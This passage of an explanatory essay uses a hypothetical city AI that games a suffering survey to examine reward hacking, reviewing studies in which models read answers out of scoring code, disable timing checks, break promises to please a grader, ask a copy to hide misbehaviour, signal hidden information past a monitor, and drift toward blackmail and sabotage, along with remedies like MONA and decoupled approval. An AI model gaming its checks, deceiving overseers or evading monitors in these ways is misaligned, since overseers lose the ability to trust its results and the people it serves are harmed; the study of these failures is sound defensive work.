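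To look for weaker effects, the researchers measured how much the injection raised the probability of each of the eleven options. If the injection had no specific effect, the matching option should gain the most about one time in eleven, or 9%. In the Qwen models, when the researchers injected the pattern for joy, calm, ocean or music, the matching option gained the most in 15% to 55% of tasks. They found no such effect in the Llama models, or for pain or sadness in either family. In one version of Qwen, the pain option gained the most in 16% of tasks, but its average gain was no larger than that of the other options.

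The patterns may have been the wrong ones. If the pattern labelled "pain" represents only the idea of pain, a model could report its own state correctly without saying that it hurts. But the result still makes these models' reports of pain harder to trust. When a developer asks one of them whether it is suffering, the answer may depend more on the wording of the question than on the model's state.

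## Would a system that understands the designers' intent still game the survey?

A current language model can explain what a city means by reducing suffering, and why frightening residents into writing lower numbers would not count. It is therefore natural to doubt that a modern system would behave like the one in the example. The objection runs as follows:

1. Current models understand what people mean by "reduce suffering".
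2. A system that understands what people mean will act on it.
3. Therefore, the survey example describes only crude optimisers that don't understand what the survey is for.

The first premise is fairly safe. Matthew Barnett discusses what follows from it in a forum post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He describes a debate over whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, should now think it easier to give AI systems human values, given that GPT-4 "seems to follow human directions and act within moral constraints pretty ...". Barnett argues that human values have turned out to be easier to specify in a usable form than many expected, since a language model already judges many situations roughly as people would. He treats whether a model will care about those values as a separate question,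 and stresses that he is not accusing MIRI of having predicted that AIs would fail to understand them.

Barnett's argument therefore supports the first premise but not the second. The model's judgment would help the city if the designers built it into the reward, for instance by having the model assess whether each message to residents was honest. But in the example, the reward depends only on the survey answers, however well the system understands their purpose. Yudkowsky had allowed for this when he granted Hibbard a flawless smile recogniser and still argued that the plan would fail.

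### From understanding to action

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, addresses the second premise. One participant imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and camping trips. The other grants that the AI would form a concept of happiness much like ours, and thinks it could do so without any labelled examples. But the AI would also learn to predict the ratings. Whenever ratings differed from happiness during training, an AI that pursued ratings would get more reward, so training would favour planning around the ratings.

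Training can favor a policy that games the survey only occasionally. Suppose the city starts with equal shares of two policies that understand its purpose equally well. One always chooses relief, while the other does so in nine months out of ten and coaxes respondents in the tenth. With the earlier rewards of 1 for relief and 2 for coaxing, the policies average 1 and 1.1 a month. Under the same training rule as before, the second policy's share grows from 50% to about 95% in 30 rounds.

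The first participant replied that a system has no detailed picture of the rating process early in training, so simpler motives, such as not hurting people, might form first and survive. But the system would have to generalise just far enough, from not stabbing or shooting people to not violating their bodies. If it goes further and treats every penalty as a clue to what raters dislike, the rule no longer protects anyone when the raters aren't looking. Similarly, if the city penalises threats and bribes, the system might learn not to pressure residents, or it might learn which kinds of pressure inspectors notice. The argument can't establish which is more likely, so the second premise has to be tested on real models.

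### Exploiting the scoring code

METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, found many cases in which a model seemed to know what its users wanted but did something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. METR's scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the running scoring code for that answer, returned it without doing the calculation, and disabled a step needed for accurate timing.

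METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. Those answers fit the objection better, because a model that misreads its instructions may do the wrong thing while trying to follow them.

METR also tried adding instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated, and ran 20 attempts with each instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview written for MIRI, reproduces METR's figures for how often o3's first reply contained a plan to cheat.

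| Added instruction | Attempts with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

None of the instructions stopped the cheating. Each attempt accounts for 5 percentage points, so the table doesn't show that asking for the intended method increased cheating.

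In tests of an earlier version of o3, METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and about 30% on another. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on the second set because the model could read the whole scoring function. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. It says people occasionally used easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

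METR acknowledges a more charitable explanation of what o3 did, which is that a model might treat METR's tests as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. The ten answers show that o3 could recognise cheating when asked, but they don't show that it considered the user's intention while planning. Either way, understanding did not lead to the intended action, so the second premise is false as a general rule.

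A year later, cheating had made one of METR's own measurements unusable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. The city would have the same problem if it discovered that some of its low answers came from threats, since discarding them might leave too few answers from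 the residents who mattered most.

OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an incident that July seemed to act mainly to understand how they were scored.

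### Does behaviour follow the grader?

These cases don't show what guided the models. The models may simply have learned tricks that earned reward in training, since, as Turner argued, reward need not become a system's goal. Watching a model on ordinary tasks won't show what guides it either, because a model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

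Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other copy, the researchers swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

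Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, did this with versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run. The run was meant only to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
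|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late version by about 68. The late version could keep a promise, and its documents had described what the leadership wanted, but it mostly did what it believed the grader would reward.

It was important to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's wishes, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model might then follow the grader to please its users.

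The researchers also tested preferences unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence over the model grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. Both were more sensitive to the grader than the original models. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

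This is the most direct evidence against the second premise, but it comes from a single training run, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released had gone through further training. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. But such side effects would have to grow during the run to explain why the late version responded so much more strongly.

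If the city's system resembled the late version of o3, telling it that officials wanted real relief would do little good as long as it believed that only the survey counted. That belief might not appear in its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, a published account of the model's safety testing, describes reasoning about graders that appeared in the model's internal activity but not in its written reasoning. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell.

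### Games with a hidden score

METR had to work out from transcripts which high scores came from cheating. In simple games, researchers can separately score whether a model does what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models on games played on small grids drawn in text. Each game has an observed reward, which a model can earn by exploiting how it is scored, and a hidden reward for doing what the designers intended.

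Tomato Watering is the game most like the survey. The player is supposed to water tomato plants but can also use a bucket to make every plant look watered.

| Model | Observed reward (maximum about 55) | Hidden reward (maximum about 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Three of the four models earned more observed reward than hidden reward. But the instructions never included the purpose of the game, so a model could collect reward from the bucket without disregarding any intention it had been told about.

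Çağatan and Zhao used another game, Boat Race, to test what happens when a model does know the purpose. A boat earns reward for crossing arrows on a track in the right direction, and it can collect this reward by going back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden reward of −9.06 without an explanation and 21.96 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, completed laps without being told to and scored 48.42.

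This is roughly what the objection predicts, since a model did better when it knew the purpose, and a model that reasoned more worked out the purpose for itself. But good behaviour can also be accidental. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the square that can shut it down for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, the two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. They found the shuttling trick at once and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. In a different game, instructions to explore more only delayed the same outcome. These models behaved like the crude optimisers in the objection, although they could read and describe the grid. Likewise, a system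 that immediately finds a message to lower the suffering reported in the survey might never try the slower work of shortening a queue.

### From gaming to other misconduct

A system that has learned to coax respondents has not necessarily learned to edit the database as well, but one kind of gaming can lead to others. Rogero describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a model that learned to cheat during training became far more likely to deceive, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

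In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then put the trained models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system for detecting misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations, while models trained on problems without loopholes did not.

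How the instructions described the task made a large difference. When they presented cheating as acceptable, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. A possible explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes also learns to disregard those wishes, while a model that has permission learns only to cheat. If so, understanding the designers' intent can make the problem worse, because a system has to know that coaxing is forbidden before training can teach it to do forbidden things.

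Nobody understands very well why the method works, and it may not always work. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

They also tried to get the same protection by changing the model's beliefs before it trained on the programming problems. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. After learning to cheat, however, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how training will change its behaviour. Officials should be just as careful about relying on a system's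 thoughtful account of why coaxing is wrong.

### Models that decline to game

More capable models don't always cheat more, according to Rogero, whose employer has long warned about these dangers. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems with contradictory tests, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude models were an exception. On SpecBench, which sets longer coding projects, more capable models cheated less.

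Some of this good behaviour may depend on the model recognising a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misconduct, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

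The difficulty of the task also matters. According to Rogero, some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions. The city's task is hard because some residents have chronic pain that no clinic can cure. After months of failing to help them, even a system that had always tried to relieve pain might start sending messages instead.

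## What would stop a system from gaming the survey?

A remedy can be worth having even if some gaming continues. In the earlier example of a system dividing its effort between relief and persuasion, true suffering was 5.50 when residents were easy to persuade (*k* = 1.5). A remedy that cut *k* to 0.5 would lower true suffering to 4.88. Ending persuasion would lower it to 4.42, so the partial remedy achieves a little over half of the possible gain. But the partial remedy would also raise reported suffering from 1.00 to 3.76, so a city that judged its remedies by the survey would conclude that this one had failed.

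### Asking people the system has not reached

The coaching policy works because the residents who receive the messages also answer the survey. The city could separate the two groups by holding a monthly lottery to pick 2,000 residents and using other software to delete any message the system addresses to them. They would use the clinics like everyone else, and only their answers would count towards the reward. Shorter queues would still lower the average, but threats would not, because nobody in the sample would receive them.

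*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar design for question-answering systems, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017. If a supervisor reads one of the system's answers, training never uses that answer as feedback. The system therefore gains nothing by writing answers that manipulate the reader, because only unread answers are used as feedback.

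People in the sample can still hear about the system's messages from their neighbours. With the earlier figures of 1 point for relief and 2 for coaxing, coaxing scores as well as relief once half of its effect reaches the sample this way. Residents may also have received messages before they were picked, so someone picked in June may have spent the spring reading that a 10 is for torture. A permanent sample who never receive messages would avoid the problem of past messages, but the system might work out where they live and move the clinics there. The system would also get no credit for useful messages, such as news of a free clinic, so it would have little reason to send them.

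### Keeping one measure out of training

The city could also collect evidence such as painkiller sales or examinations by doctors who don't know which programme a patient was in. An experiment by Uesato and colleagues suggests keeping at least one measure out of the reward.

In one experiment, researchers used a three-dimensional computer game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could raise it by moving a block. An agent with ordinary training tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true score of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent that could not tamper with its reward. The researchers then trained a detector, which caught every episode of tampering by another ordinary agent. But when they built the detector's output into the reward, the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time.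 It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

Uesato and colleagues point out that developers can instead use a detector to decide whether to release a system. The city could likewise use the doctors' examinations to decide whether to continue the programme, without rewarding the system for the results. It might not need many examinations. In the self-training experiments on maths, correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop, though an examination is a weaker check than an answer key.

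This protection weakens with repeated use, because officials who reject one version after another until one passes are selecting for whatever passes the examination. The extra measure also has to be harder to influence than the survey. For example, the woman who has learned to think little of her back pain may also buy fewer painkillers, so her purchases could fall without her pain easing.

### Asking again when the consequences are known

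Some false messages lower residents' reported suffering only until the residents learn the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether later ratings would discourage such messages. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them.

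One chatbot learned from ratings that a simulated shopper gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and shown the shopper whether the product had the feature. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained each way and rate them twice. True utility in the table is 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable one.

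| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings barely differed, although one chatbot left people much worse off. Simulated outcomes can help even if they are sometimes wrong. The simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated result by exaggerating.

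The city could repeat its question after three months, when a resident would know that the system had never booked her operation. This works only if residents later find out that the message misled them. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but no later event would show the woman with back pain that she used to rate the same pain a 6 instead of a 4. Waiting also makes residents rely more on memory.

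### Paying for honest answers

A resident who lowers her answer for a voucher knows the truth from the start, so the city might try paying her to tell it. The difficulty is that nobody can check her answer. Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this in 2004, called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes how the scheme then compares the actual share of each answer with the share people predicted. The payment for an answer is

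log (actual share / predicted share).

Suppose the survey asks only whether a resident suffers badly. If 40% say yes when the typical prediction was 30%, each "yes" earns log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29 points, and each "no" earns log(0.6/0.7), or about −0.15. People tend to treat their own condition as evidence about other people's. Someone who suffers badly therefore expects bad suffering to be more common than the rest of the city thinks, and so expects "yes" to earn points. Residents also earn points for accurate predictions.

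*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related scheme to language models, rewarding each answer for how much it helps predict others' answers. It proves that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But there can be other equilibria, and according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), Prelec's scheme has dishonest ones whose rewards are at least as high.

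*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the scheme to train language models, describes a failure in which one group's answers had collapsed onto a single option while its predictions still varied, and the group received generous scores instead of zero. Similarly, if every frightened resident answered 4 but the typical prediction was that half would, each would earn log 2, about 0.69, for that answer.

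The coaching policy is particularly damaging here. Prelec showed that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already have public information about how common each answer is. Telling residents that most neighbours answer 3 or 4 gives them such information, whether or not it is true. A resident who believes it no longer uses her own pain to estimate theirs. Payment also cannot undo a change in what she believes about herself, since the woman with back pain would be paid for honestly answering 4.

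### Rating actions before they take effect

Instead of repairing the survey, the city could have an official rate the system's actions. Uesato and colleagues compared training a model to solve maths problems using feedback on its final answers with using feedback on each step of its reasoning. Both methods left similar numbers of wrong answers. But among correct answers, the best model trained by reinforcement on final answers alone had made a mistake in its reasoning 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for one trained on step-by-step ratings. These figures are noisy because raters often disagreed. A low survey figure in the city is like a correct final answer that the system may have reached through a bad step, such as a threat.

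If an official rates a proposed action before the system carries it out, the action can't yet have influenced the official. But approving every action in advance would be slow, so Uesato, Kumar and their co-workers tested a shortcut called decoupled approval. The system independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one, an official rates the other, and training uses the rating only to adjust how often the system chooses the rated action.

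Suppose the official rates relief at 1 and threats at −1, but each threat the system carries out intimidates her into adding 3 to her next rating. If she rates the action the system has just taken, threats score 2 and relief scores 1. Under decoupled approval, if half the actions carried out are threats, intimidation adds an average of 1.5 to both ratings. Relief then averages 2.5 and threats average 0.5, so the ratings still reflect the official's real preference for relief.

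In the apple game, one kind of learner tampered in 18% of episodes when it received ratings of its own actions and in 6% with decoupled approval. The agent that could not tamper with its reward also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so much of the remaining tampering was probably accidental. With another learning method, decoupled approval lowered the rate from 26% to 12%. The ratings came from software trained on the true rewards, which made them more accurate than ratings from anyone the city could hire.

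The method assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. It can fail if an action raises its own rating more than the others, for example if the system persuades officials that comparing neighbours' answers is good for morale. Officials also have to recognise coaxing. If they reject only crude threats, the system may learn subtler ones, as the booking chatbot did when a filter removed its false claims.

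### Plans that take several steps

Officials may approve each action separately and miss a plan that connects them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by limiting how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it:

credit = reward now + later rewards.

Their method replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

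credit = reward now + overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness.

The messages about torture take six months to lower the suffering that people report in the survey. Under this method, the system's reward for the messages would depend only on what an official expected them to achieve when it sent them.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended partly on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

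In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to signal nationality through its tone, making the same finances sound more worrying when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

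The smuggling returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the results of decisions made by an unchanging copy of the model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues about using consequences as feedback, at least for very capable future systems. Both sides have identified a real problem, since forecasts fail when a system can mislead people about the future, as the shopping chatbot did, and later ratings fail when the system can arrange what people will see. The city faces both problems, because later ratings would expose the invented operation but could reward the year of messages about torture.

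MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step. If this month's survey answers counted as immediate reward, a system could still gain by threatening respondents into reporting less suffering. Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a problem MONA can't solve. MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would foresee. The researchers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first.

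### Taking the respondent out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes giving a system credit only for effects that follow an approved path in the causal graph, which for the city is the one through suffering. The reward would be

−(*s* + *g*₀),

where *s* is suffering under the system's actual policy and *g*₀ is what the gap would have been under some default, such as sending no messages. The treatment policy still scores −4, but the coaching policy now scores −6.

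In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long route is worth 1, but a person blocks the short route. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into a river. If the reward is computed as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. It can still take the short route if the person happens to fall in.

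The city observes only the sum of *s* and *g*, so it needs a causal model that separates them to calculate the new reward. Experiments alone generally cannot identify these effects once they extend over several steps. The method also removes only the incentive to change people. In a simulated news service, users' preferences drifted more slowly without any meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift continued because users grew to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

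A penalty can discourage such side effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how users' tastes change, then penalised a recommender for causing changes that departed from "safe shifts". They defined safe shifts in two ways, as tastes staying the same as at the start and as tastes changing the way they would under random recommendations.

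| Value of what users chose | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender lost about 30% of its engagement, but its recommendations became far better by the other two standards. The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to be worth manipulating. When the researchers estimated the same values with the learned model, they got 1.28 for the unpenalised recommender by users' initial tastes. The model therefore missed part of the harm, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

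In the city, a penalty could discourage lessons that teach people to save a rating of 10 for torture. It could also discourage therapy that changes how patients think about pain, unless somebody had listed that change as safe.

### Restricting the system

The city could also keep the system's behavior close to what it was before training. *Correlated Proxies* shows that if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the original policy, then the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty for departing from that policy sets a lower limit on the true improvement. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

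Laidlaw and his co-authors recommend a different penalty from the usual KL divergence. Theirs uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*))² / *Q*(*o*),

which punishes a system much more for doing things the original almost never did. Recall the policy that produced a once-in-a-trillion output once in a thousand times. Its KL divergence was only 0.02, but its χ² divergence is about a million.

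The penalty also applies to the situations a system brings about, as well as to its actions. Adding one sentence to a monthly reminder changes the system's behaviour only slightly, but it could frighten people across the city. Penalties of this kind led to better true performance than penalties on actions alone in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model.

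If the city's old practice involved no coaxing, this would heavily penalize coaxing. If its reminders already pressured people a little, the system could pressure them somewhat more. Evening appointments would also be penalized if no clinic had ever offered them.

A short list of permitted actions, like the one in the chronic pain trial, is simpler. The city could let its system move money and appointments but send only messages that doctors had written. *Correlated Proxies* notes that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. Most lists would let the system move money to a clinic that hands out sedatives. And if doctors supplied twenty reminders, training would still favour the one that happened to be best at coaxing people to report less suffering.

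### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Survey people not contacted | Messages don't reach them indirectly | Useful messages earn nothing |
| Measure kept out of training | The system can't influence it as well | Examinations, and restraint in using them |
| Later ratings | Time exposes the deception | Delay and weaker memory |
| Payment for honesty | Respondents know their state and expect others to be honest | Payments and a harder survey |
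| Decoupled approval | Tampering affects all ratings equally | Officials' time |
| MONA | Officials can judge a plan's usefulness in advance | Good strategies nobody foresees |
| Path-specific objective | A model can separate suffering from the gap | Building and testing the model |
| Penalty for shifts | Someone can say which changes are safe | Some beneficial changes |
| Staying near old practice | Old practice was sound and the survey tracked suffering under it | Slower innovation |
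| List of permitted actions | Its authors foresaw the ways to coax | Useful actions left off the list |

Remedies that share an assumption are likely to fail together. Decoupled approval, MONA and the list of permitted actions all depend on officials recognising coaxing in advance, so using all three gives little protection against a kind of coaxing that nobody has thought of. Path-specific objectives and penalties for shifts both need a good model of how residents change, and a city would struggle to check that model.

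It would be better to combine safeguards that rely on different assumptions. The city could start with a short list of permitted actions and a survey of people the system had not contacted, since neither requires a model of residents' minds. It could then have doctors examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients a year and keep the results out of the reward. If the list had allowed the sedative clinic, the survey would show a fall in reported suffering, but the doctors would find patients too drowsy to describe their pain.
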